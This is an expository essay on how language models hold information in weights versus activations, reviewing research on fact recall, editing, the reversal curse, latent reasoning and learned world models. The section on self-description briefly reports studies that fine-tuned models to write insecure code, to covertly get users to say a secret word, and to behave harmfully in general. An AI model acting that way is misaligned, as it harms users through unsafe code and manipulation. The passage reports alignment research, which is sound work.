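Researchers have studied facts in language models more than any other kind of stored information. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case, which works like the key-value memories of Geva and colleagues. The model first combines the words "Michael" and "Jordan" into a pattern for the basketball player, and this pattern acts as a key that retrieves the patterns for "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the idea to a single large weight from a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge to a unit for "in San Francisco". The weight makes the second unit turn on when the first does, and it carries the fact only because of what the two units stand for.

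In both examples, recall produces a token of the answer that was not there before. Real models seem to do the same, though less neatly. Most researchers now say that early layers combine the information from a whole name at its last word, feed-forward layers there add what the model has stored about the person or thing, and later layers pick out the part that answers the question. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early feed-forward layers matter most for storing facts in GPT models, the family behind ChatGPT.

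Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced the middle stage in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion weights. One of their prompts was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the activations for the name after each layer in turn, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model would still answer "German". In their illustration, this was layer 9. They then tried to skip layers before that point by filling the gaps with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". Layers 4 and 8 were enough for the model to answer "German".

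For most facts, the models needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and could use a different set when the researchers blocked the usual one. The answer therefore becomes available only a few layers after the model first reads the name. Strictly, the experiment shows only that the activations by then contain enough for later layers to produce "German". But Hochman and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple calculation could decode many such facts from a name's activations, which makes it likely that a token of the answer has formed.

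A network can also fail to recall a stored fact if the input arrives in the wrong form. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) examined models that combine a language model with an image-processing system. The language models used early feed-forward layers to recall facts about something named in the text. Three of the combined models, all of the LLaVA type, could not do this when given a picture instead, although two models of other types could. Unlike a database entry, which is available to any routine that can look it up, these facts depend on the right pattern reaching the right layer in time.

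### What editing a fact changes

In the early 2020s, Meng and colleagues developed ROME and MEMIT, two methods for editing facts in a model by changing the weights of one or a few feed-forward layers. An edit might make a model output that Marie Curie discovered krypton. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that the old fact usually survives the edit, although people had commonly described the edit as overwriting it.

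Researchers edited thousands of facts in three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights. They then searched for a single set of positions in an edited layer where setting the weights to zero would undo many different edits. The sets they found contained between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's edited weights. When they applied a set to edits not used in the search, the model again preferred the original answer in 68% to 82% of cases. The set could not have held those answers, so they must have remained elsewhere in the model. The edits had worked by adding an unusually strong signal, which later layers attended to at the expense of the old fact.

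This adds to the doubt about the evidence Budding drew from Meng's edits, because such a signal could override each answer's cause even if every answer had a separate one. Hochman and colleagues also found that models can recall a fact by more than one route, which suggests that removing one component would often leave the fact available.

Edits also spread poorly to related facts. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), the model still names the same mother after an edit changes who Alice's father is, even where the family relationships imply a different one. Holmov and colleagues think that edits fail to spread because they only suppress what the model knew. But even replacing the old fact completely might not be enough. Like FIXIT's plug rule, an association between two patterns works in the situation that triggers it and need not be available as a premise for other conclusions.

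A transformer can be built so that its facts are easier to separate. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes networks with a feed-forward component that stores which author wrote which book. Swapping in a component with different pairings made the networks only about 3% worse at predicting the other words in their sentences. The component resembles a removable database, although its facts are still stored in weights that no other part of the network reads.

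### Splitting weights into mechanisms

To make weights easier to understand, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained networks on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could do the task to a standard fixed in advance. These circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than the circuits in ordinary networks of similar ability.

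One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this had nine connections. One unit came on for any quotation mark, and another was positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head used the first unit to find the opening mark and copied the value of the second, which determined the closing mark. Keeping only this circuit preserved the network's performance on the task, and deleting it made performance much worse. The second unit explicitly represented the kind of mark, but the rule that the marks should match was in the nine connections, which makes the network a trained counterpart of the hardwired CHESS.

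Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, and they had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Most individual weights also remain hard to describe. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single weights to zero, recorded where a network's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when each weight mattered. On new text, the rules held up reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse networks, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary networks.

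*Parameter decomposition* tries to find better units than single weights in an ordinary network. The network that turns fractions upside down shows the idea. Its four weights can be split into one part that keeps the first activation and another that reverses the sign of the second. But they are also the sum of these two parts:

| | Weights for the new first activation | Weights for the new second activation |
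|---|---|---|
| Move the numerator to the bottom | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Move the denominator to the top | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |

Each column adds up to the original weights, 1 and 0 in the first and 0 and −1 in the second, so the sums can't be used to choose between the two ways of splitting them. Suppose the network sometimes receives a numerator with no denominator. A numerator of 3 alone has activations of 3 and 3. The part that moves the denominator then adds nothing and could be removed, but the other split would still need both its parts. A method for finding parts that can often be left out would therefore select the split in the table.

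Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this principle to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They left out the weights that convert words to activations and back, which make up more than half. They split the rest into 9,972 active parts, each of which responds to one pattern of activation and adds another. On average, the model needed 205 of these parts, about 2%, at each point in a text.

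To check the result, they ran the model with different parts switched on. They compared its error in predicting the next word with the error that the original model had reached at various stages of its training:

| Parts in use | Prediction error | Share of the original's training that gives the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts in full, the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
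| Needed parts alone, by various cut-offs | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8% to 12% |

The needed parts thus reproduce a much less trained model. The researchers also found ways of weakening the parts classed as unneeded that drastically changed the output, so those parts can matter in combination. Some parts have recognisable functions, such as completing emoticons, and the researchers could alter that behaviour by editing one part by hand, though they had picked an easy example. These parts are the kind of component that Davies's test requires, one that helps produce many related outputs, but they are not tokens, because the network does not read them.

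### What "most" could measure

Whether a trained network holds most of its information inexplicitly depends on the unit we count. If the unit is a stored fact, the claim is almost certainly true of language models. Between questions, all their facts are in the weights, and while they answer a question, only a few facts can have tokens. The share with tokens should be even smaller in larger models. Doubling the number of units in every layer doubles a network's activations but roughly quadruples its weights, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites several experiments in which trained models stored facts at about the best rate that theory allows for their size.

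We learn little from that result about what happens when a model uses a fact, which is when recall seems to produce a token. There is also no agreed way to count facts. "Merkel's mother tongue is German" and "Merkel grew up speaking German" might be one fact or two, and a model may have several ways to recall either.

Counting rules gives an even more one-sided answer, because wherever these researchers traced a rule in a network, they found it in the weights or in attention patterns that the weights produce. As with a hardwired computer, this leaves open how the facts are stored. The number of rules also depends on how one divides the weights, just as Evans's example language can be described with 100 axioms or with 21. Bushnaq and colleagues' 9,972 parts come from a method that rewards using few parts at a time, and a different reward could have produced a different number.

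Shares of performance measure how much of a network's behaviour an analysis has captured, and they vary with the scale. With the strictest cut-off, keeping only the needed parts of Bushnaq and colleagues' model loses 92% of the training by one measure. By another, the prediction error rises by 11%, and the typical probability of the correct next word falls from about 6.7% to 4.9%. None of these figures divides the performance between tokens and weights, and it is hard to see how any figure could. Each unit multiplies activations by weights, so asking which contributed more is like asking whether a field's area comes more from its length or its width.

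The share of single weights with a short description also does not show whether the remaining weights hold information that is spread over many weights. If 99% of the weights in an ordinary network have no short description, some of them may hold nothing useful.

To get a more informative count, researchers could take a random sample of a network's successes, work out what information explains each one, and check whether that information has a token at the time. The experiments so far used more favourable cases. Jenner and colleagues kept one puzzle in 40, Hochman and colleagues used facts that their models recalled correctly, and Gao and colleagues picked three simple-looking circuits to work out by hand.

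## Experiments comparing what is trained in with what is stated in the prompt

Cummins holds that CHESS cannot use its queen rule as a premise because a system's instructions "are not represented to the system at all". He could illustrate this only with imaginary programs, but language models allow a test because a researcher can give a model the same fact in two ways. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on a small set of new texts, which changes its weights. Stating the fact in the *prompt*, the text the model receives at run time, leaves the weights unchanged and encodes the fact in activations. If weights are like a program and Cummins is right about programs, the model should be able to draw conclusions from the prompted fact that it cannot draw from the trained-in one.

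### One fact learned in two ways

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented 90 celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, on short sentences about them. For example, they trained it on 30 wordings of the fact that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", all with the name before the description. For another group of celebrities the description always came first, and for a third group they included both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are true in either order.

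The researchers then asked questions in wordings that the model had not seen. When a question gave a name from Barrington's group, the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, produced the right description half the time. When a question gave the description and asked for the name, it was never right. For comparison, the researchers took models without this fine-tuning, stated a fact in the prompt along with three examples of the task, and asked for it in the other order:

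| Order of the stated fact | Trained in, asked in the same order | Trained in, asked in reverse | In the prompt, asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

They called the failure the reversal curse. It also seemed to affect what models had learned in their original training. GPT-4 could name a famous person's parent 79% of the time, but could name the famous child from the parent's name only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This second experiment is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order had occurred in GPT-4's training texts.

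A toy network shows why the two conditions differ. Suppose it has an input unit and an output unit each for Daphne Barrington and her film, and all the weights between them start at 0. Training on "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'" rewards the network for predicting the film from the name, so the weight from the name's input to the film's output rises to 1. Nothing in the sentence requires the network to predict the name from the film, so that weight stays at 0. When the network is then asked who directed the film, it gives Barrington and every other director the same score of 0. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified model trained in one direction, the right answer to the reversed question ties with all the wrong ones. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal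 Curse* (2026) explains that this happens because ordinary language models learn to predict each word only from the words before it.

When the sentence is in the prompt, the network has activations for both the name and the film while it processes the question. An attention head can match the film in the question with the film in the earlier sentence and copy the name next to it, so it matters much less whether the name or the film comes first in that sentence.

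The trained-in fact therefore behaves like FIXIT's plug rule, which works only in the situation that triggers it. Berglund and colleagues point out that language models learn to write what people would write, so a model might have inferred the reversed fact in training without producing it when asked. To look for signs of this, they compared the probability the model gave to the right name with the probability it gave to a random one. In 12 training runs, on models of four sizes, they found no detectable difference.

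### The same texts in training and in the prompt

The prompts in that experiment contained only a few statements, while the fine-tuned model was trained on 3,600 documents. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison fairer. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of texts or put the whole set in its prompt. For the largest sets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the texts overlapped and very long prompts made the model perform worse. They then measured the probability the model assigned to each of several possible answers.

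On the invented celebrities, the model was nearly always right about reversed facts when the texts were in the prompt and nearly always wrong after fine-tuning. Guessing among the four possible names would have been right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model did worse because, for every question, it favored names it had learned to produce after a description. This bias caused part of its failure and could have hidden weak learning of the right answer.

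The researchers also built a larger set of facts about real categories, such as dogs and mammals, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. The model might learn that "gruds" are a type of "abmes" and that abmes are "rony", which stands for warm-blooded. It had to judge whether abmes include gruds, which reverses a stated fact, or whether gruds are rony, which combines two. Prompting did better than fine-tuning on both kinds of question, but it hardly helped when the model had to work out everything about a category from one fact.

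Here, unlike with the celebrities, the fine-tuned model also answered reversed questions better than chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the surrounding facts gave the model another way to answer. If it has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it may link eagles to birds through the wings without reversing the first statement. A correct answer to a reversed question therefore doesn't prove that the model used the original fact as a premise.

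The advantage of prompting also depends on the model and the material, and a model can't always reason from a fact stated in its prompt. A smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some questions, including those that combined two facts. Prompting also became much less accurate when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

Experiments on rules give a different result from experiments on facts. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages, whose grammars define exactly which strings of symbols belong to them. Fine-tuning was better for recognising new strings of the kind the model had learned from, and the two methods did equally well on other kinds. This fits Cummins's distinction quite well. A model can tell whether a string is grammatical just by applying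 the grammar, and training is good at producing systems that apply rules. Answering a reversed question about a film director requires the model to use a stored fact in a way it never practised in training.

### Repairing the reversal

Changing the training data can enable models to pass the reversal test. Lampinen and colleagues put the training texts in a prompt, asked a model to write out what followed from them, and added the results to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as the prompted one, and often better. But the instructions to the model writing the new data included examples of reversing a statement, so that data probably contained many of the reversals being tested, in which case the fine-tuned model had simply learned the second direction as well.

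Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models after a repair that does not require writing out the reversed facts. They showed a 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 each sentence first with some words hidden and then in full. When the hidden part was Barrington's name, the model had to supply it from the film. On reversed facts about the invented celebrities, ordinary training gave close to 0% and this method gave 45%. BERT, an older type of model that can use the words on both sides of a gap, reached 86%. Both models fell back to 0% if the researchers never hid the names, so success depended on practice in producing the name from the description.

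The researchers compared activations in the feed-forward layers just before a model answered each question, to see whether the two directions shared a stored fact. In Gemma, the activations for a fact and its reversal were about as different as those for two unrelated facts. A simple probe could not distinguish the difference in activations between a fact and its reversal from the difference between that fact and a random one. The researchers conclude that the models seem to store the two directions as separate entries. In the toy network, the second weight had also risen to 1, and either weight could be removed without affecting the other.

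The evidence does not prove this. One set of activations leads to the name of a film and the other to the name of a person, so they would probably differ even if both came from one stored fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues reply that the two should still be more similar than activations for unrelated facts, which is reasonable, but they acknowledge that their probe could detect only simple, linear relationships. A lesion of the kind Gareth Evans imagined would test this more directly. If the model could still go from the film to Barrington after losing whatever lets it go from Barrington to the film, the entries would be separate.

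### Putting two trained-in facts together

An inference may also need two facts that a model learned at different times. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, among them Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional couples. A model might learn from one document that Russ is married to Hay and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The question combining these facts was where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 couples, the training data included this question with its answer, to teach the models how to do the task. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 couples.

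The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly, but they did no better than chance on the combined question when they had to name the city immediately. Most did well when they could write out their reasoning first.

The difference arises because a language model produces one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. Once the model has written "Russ is married to Hay", the word "Hay" is in its input just as if a user had typed it, and the model can then recall where Hay was born. Written reasoning therefore turns a trained-in fact into a prompted one, so any experiment that compares the two conditions has to forbid written reasoning, or at least separate the answers that used it from those that did not.

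CHESS has no such way of getting at its queen rule, because it never prints the rule and reads it back. For language models, Cummins's claim needs a time limit, because information that is unavailable as a premise while a model produces one word may be available a sentence later. The model still needs a cue, however. "Russ" is enough to prompt "Hay", but the title "A Journey Through Time" does not prompt "Daphne Barrington". A model might find her name by listing every director it can recall and writing down what each one directed, but this search through its own memory could take a very long time.

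The model may have had a token for Hay even though it failed to answer at once. Balesni and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often worked out the middle item of such a chain, but later layers failed to use it. They suspect something similar happened here. In training, the model learned to produce a pattern for "Hay" that makes it write the word, and separately learned to recall Showing when it reads the word. The pattern that makes it write "Hay" may not be suitable for recalling Showing. They tried training the first fact into the earlier layers and the second into the later ones, and also tried rewarding the model for forming a pattern for the middle item, but neither worked. The order of the layers could not have been the whole problem, since about half the pairs should have been in the right order by luck.

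Llama could sometimes answer immediately, without any fine-tuning, when both facts were in the prompt among facts about ten other couples. It could also answer immediately when the two facts had always appeared in the same training document, but in that case it may have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing.

Llama could also combine two facts it had learned separately, provided that one came from its original training. For example, it learned in fine-tuning that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, and it had learned who created Scala in its original training. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. It would have answered about 64% if it had always combined the facts it could recall. So a model can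 use a trained-in fact as a step in an inference it never writes down, although Llama usually failed to do so.

Later models are better at this. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, published in January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Few texts would connect Tesla's age at death, 86, with radon, so the models are unlikely to have memorized most of these answers. But the questions used facts the models already knew, so they do not show how Gemini would do with two facts learned in separate rounds of fine-tuning. The failures of 2024 are best read as limits of particular models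 and training methods, not as evidence for a general law that trained-in information cannot enter into reasoning.

### Facts that no training text states

A model can also learn a fact that appears in none of its training texts. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between well-known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". One text might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. A single distance leaves a whole circle of possible places on the globe, but the circles from several cities cross near one point, in this case Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so no single text revealed much about its location.

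The fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time when asked directly which city a label stood for, without writing out any reasoning. They could also say which country it was in. When choosing a typical food from among the foods of neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%. In another task, the models learned to predict the outputs of simple functions such as x + 14. Many could then write a definition of the function and work backwards from an output to the input, although they had been trained only in the forward direction. The researchers suggest that the models avoided the reversal curse here because they could already invert functions. The models performed poorly when each training example came from one of two unnamed functions and they had to identify both.

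Fine-tuning beat prompting in this study, which seems to contradict the comparison by Lampinen and colleagues, but fine-tuning used up to 32,000 examples while the prompt could hold at most 200. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) shows theoretically that if all the training material fits in the prompt and the model retains it, fine-tuning can do better only to the extent that the model fails to use what the prompt contains. Here most of the material did not fit, so the additional data alone could explain the result. Still, raising the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 200 made almost no difference, which suggests that GPT-3.5 was also making poor use of the examples it had.

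Does the fine-tuned model represent the fact that City 50337 is Paris? It gives the right country and food, as if it could use that fact as a premise. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, investigated how this might work in a version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights. They replaced fine-tuning with a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations wherever the label appeared. With a suitable vector, the model answered questions about the hidden city about as well as it did after fine-tuning, or better. Their explanation is that the model already has a way of representing the city and many uses for that representation, so training only has to make the label activate it.

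If so, the model has the identity of City 50337 much as it has the location of the Eiffel Tower. The information is inexplicit between questions and is present as a token once the label appears. The results for the functions fit this explanation less neatly. The vectors that worked bore little resemblance to the difference between the model's normal activations for the function and for its label, and repeated training runs produced different vectors, so several patterns can apparently have the same effect.

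### Models that describe their own training

The cases so far have mostly involved facts. A closer parallel to the queen rule would be a model that has learned only to act a certain way and is then asked to describe what it does. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose the riskier of two options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a guaranteed smaller sum. The training examples never described the choices as risky or asked the models about themselves, but afterwards the models often described themselves as inclined to take risks.

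Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated this experiment with a Gemma 2 model in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. After a very small change to a single layer, all the model's test answers described it correctly. After a similar change to another model, 85% of its answers acknowledged that it wrote insecure code. A third model had learned to get people to say a secret word in conversation, without being told that this was a game. Its answers fitted the word 66% of the time when the word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

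Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tracked how a model described its own behaviour as that behaviour changed. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that made it behave harmfully in general, and then on data that reversed the effect. The model rated itself as more harmful after the first step and less harmful after the second.

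On Cummins's account, CHESS could not report its queen rule because it does not represent the rule. One possible explanation of these results is that training turned an executed rule into a represented one, which the model then reads and reports. Another is that training added a second disposition, so the model has one tendency to choose risky options and another to call itself risky, just as repaired models seem to have one entry for going from Barrington to the film and another for going back.

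Experiments with steering vectors count against the idea that a model has separate tendencies for making choices and for describing them. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on risky or safe choices mostly adds the same vector to the activations whatever the text is about. When they trained a vector directly on the choices, the model also described itself correctly, so one addition to the activations was enough for both. The words that the vector for safe behaviour made most likely included "cautious" and words for reduction in several languages. Bozoukov and colleagues found that single vectors also worked for insecure code and the secret word.

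But a pattern that means "risk" differs from the rule "when offered a choice, take the riskier option". In the hardwired CHESS, a signal on a wire could mean "move the queen now", while the general rule lay in where the wire ran. The pattern is like that signal. It makes the model more likely to pick the risky option when choosing between lotteries, and more likely to pick the word "risk" when describing itself. One test question was whether the model preferred risk or safety, to be answered in one word. That is itself a choice between a risky option and a safe one, so a model could answer correctly without representing anything about itself.

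A control question about somebody else would help to separate these possibilities. If the model also described its users and rivals as risk-loving, its correct description of itself would be a side effect of a general focus on risk. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) applies a similar standard to models in ordinary use. Different models agree with much the same statements, so a model can predict its own answers fairly well by describing a typical model. A test of self-knowledge therefore has to use behaviour that distinguishes the model from others, and by this standard the study found that the models' self-descriptions were generic. It adds that fine-tuning might still teach them self-knowledge, because normal training does not reward it.

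A single push towards a concept cannot explain all the evidence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for the features of each option. A model might learn, for example, to give three times as much weight to the size of a flat as to its distance from the station. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. A general tilt towards a word such as "size" could hardly explain this, because the models also had to get the amounts right. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour changed their predictions when further training changed the behaviour, which suggests that prediction and behaviour had a common source.

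Even so, a model may produce these reports without reading a rule. It could imagine several choices between two flats, register which one it favours each time, and estimate the weights from the results. The doctors who helped build MYCIN may have done much the same when they worked out rules from their own decisions. If a model does this, it represents the rule while answering the question, but its ordinary choices still come from a rule that it executes without representing it.

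*Introspection Adapters* (2026) treats models' untrained descriptions of what they have learned as unreliable, and adds a component trained to produce better ones. This adapter is an extra disposition to report, but it also works on many kinds of behaviour that its training did not cover, so it must respond to something about the model it is attached to. In that respect it resembles MYCIN's explanation routine, which could print any diagnostic rule in MYCIN's memory. But programmers had stored those rules in a form the routine could read, whereas nobody has yet established what the adapter responds to.

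## Experiments that change the surroundings, and a theorem about reading knowledge off behaviour

Cummins's directions to his house became wrong when the town built an extra lane, although their wording stayed the same. This suggests that we can test for domain-implicit information by changing a system's task domain, leaving the system itself unchanged, and checking whether information that was true becomes false or useless.

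The test alone cannot show whether the information had a token. A visitor who trusted a street map from before the town built the lane could also stop at the wrong corner, even though a map is an explicit representation for anyone who can read it. A failure after the change shows only that the system relied on the old streets and did not detect the new one.

A detour is a more informative change because it moves the visitor without changing the streets. Suppose a road closure forces her one block east. She can plan a new route from there if she has a map, but not if she has only directions, which cover just the original route. Even this test can mislead, since a visitor with a perfect map will get lost if she is wrong about which corner she is on.

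### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used detours to test transformers that had learned to give directions in Manhattan. They started with a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, and records of where real taxi rides began and ended. Each training text named a starting intersection and a destination, and listed the compass direction of every move between them. The map itself was not in the training data. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, and another from 91 million random walks through the streets. A third learned from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic.

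On new pairs of starting points and destinations, between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were possible to drive. The shortest-path network found the shortest route 97% of the time. The move that the networks rated most likely was almost always legal.

But legal moves can be weak evidence. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board. They therefore took pairs of different routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination, and checked whether a network allowed the same continuations after both. The shortest-path network scored 0.10 out of 1 and the random-walk network 0.50. Cummins's visitor faced a similar question about the routes to his house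 and Paul's.

The researchers also tried to draw the map that the random-walk network's routes implied. They generated routes for 6,400 pairs of intersections and fitted streets to them, adding a false street only when no real one fit. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To see whether occasional errors could explain this, they put random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map they drew from those routes was much closer to the real one.

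For the detours, they sometimes replaced the network's chosen move with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid:

| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Network trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

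When they instead forced the legal move that the network rated least likely, at 75% of moves, the random-walk network's success fell to 51%.

The shortest-path network resembles a visitor who has excellent directions for thousands of trips but no map. Unlike the visitor, who can fill in what her directions leave out by looking at the streets as she drives, the network must get any information about the streets from its weights. It relies on its surroundings in another way, much as CHESS's tactics relied on how opponents replied. Every taxi in its training kept to a shortest route, so the network never had to find its way from anywhere off that route.

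### A good map in a network that gets lost

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a nearly perfect map of Manhattan inside the random-walk network, although the strange map suggests that even this network had only muddled information about the city. They averaged the network's activations at each intersection, then located the taxi by comparing new activations with these averages. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was right at least 90% of the time.

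The researchers then tested whether the network used the patterns. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's intersection with the pattern for another intersection, from which the destination lay in a different direction. In 93% of 200 tests, the network chose the move that would have been right from the other intersection. It never chose that move without the replacement, and it chose it 8% of the time when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection. The network therefore has tokens for intersections, but the streets that join them may be in the weights instead. When the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection and supplied a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most on 76.6% of streets.

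The network fails because it sometimes confuses one intersection with another. It fits patterns for more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activations, so the patterns overlap. Late in a long trip, with the destination still far away, the pattern for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for a wrong one can become stronger. The network may then choose a move that is legal only at the wrong intersection. Training trips typically started 9 moves from their destination, but the trips used to draw the strange map started 32 moves away.

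When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern after every move, the share of these long trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success in their version of the hardest detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The comparison of routes to the same intersection had also been misleading. Of the 146 pairs they examined, 94 failed the test, but the network's activations gave the correct intersection after both routes in all 146.

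In the shortest-path network, the same method located the taxi reliably at only 12.7% of intersections. Swapping patterns usually worked at only 14.9% of intersections, compared with 94.0% in the random-walk network. Vafa and colleagues' probe, however, had identified the current intersection in 91% of examples from the shortest-path network. The two results may be compatible, because a few busy intersections can dominate an average over examples, and the two teams read the activations differently. The shortest-path network did have a pattern for the direction of its destination, which influenced its moves.

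Both networks therefore failed under heavy detours for different reasons, and their routes alone did not show this. The difference probably comes mainly from the training data, since a random walk often leads a taxi away from its destination. The training objective also matters. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer has access to every earlier move, so ordinary training does not force it to keep a compact summary of where it is. They also trained networks to predict their own next internal state. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two small random-walk networks, this training raised the share of street connections they could decode from 81.9% to 94.8%, but raised success with detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

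### Networks that predict orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, changed the task but not the surroundings. They trained a transformer on the positions of the sun and planets, recorded at regular intervals, in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of later positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. Kepler could also predict orbits, by treating them as ellipses. Newton went further and explained them by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the bodies' masses and r is the distance between them.

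To see whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces as examples. A network that already had the law should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they ran the search on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they found Newton's law every time.

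This test was demanding because the planet's positions alone don't determine how large the force is. When a planet is much lighter than its sun, its path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does. The positions do determine the distance, however, and three of the five formulas left the distance out.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not compute distances. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks continuous coordinates and added noise in training to make them more stable. They then varied how many past positions a network could use:

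| Positions available | Fit (R²) when decoding the force | Fit (R²) when decoding the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network with a long history thus seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, and it also made the more accurate long-range predictions. So a network that fails a test for Newton's law may still have other general information, rather than only a collection of tricks. But Liu and colleagues only decoded these quantities and did not test whether changing them would change the predictions.

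A test could easily miss the difference between these networks. Suppose gravity began to weaken with the cube of the distance instead of the square. Planets would no longer move in ellipses, so the network that fits ellipses would go wrong, but so would the network that computes Newton's force. Now suppose instead that a rocket gives the planet a single push, which, like a detour, changes where the planet is going without changing the law. The network that computes the force should recover as soon as it has two positions from after the push, while the other would still be fitting an ellipse to positions from before it.

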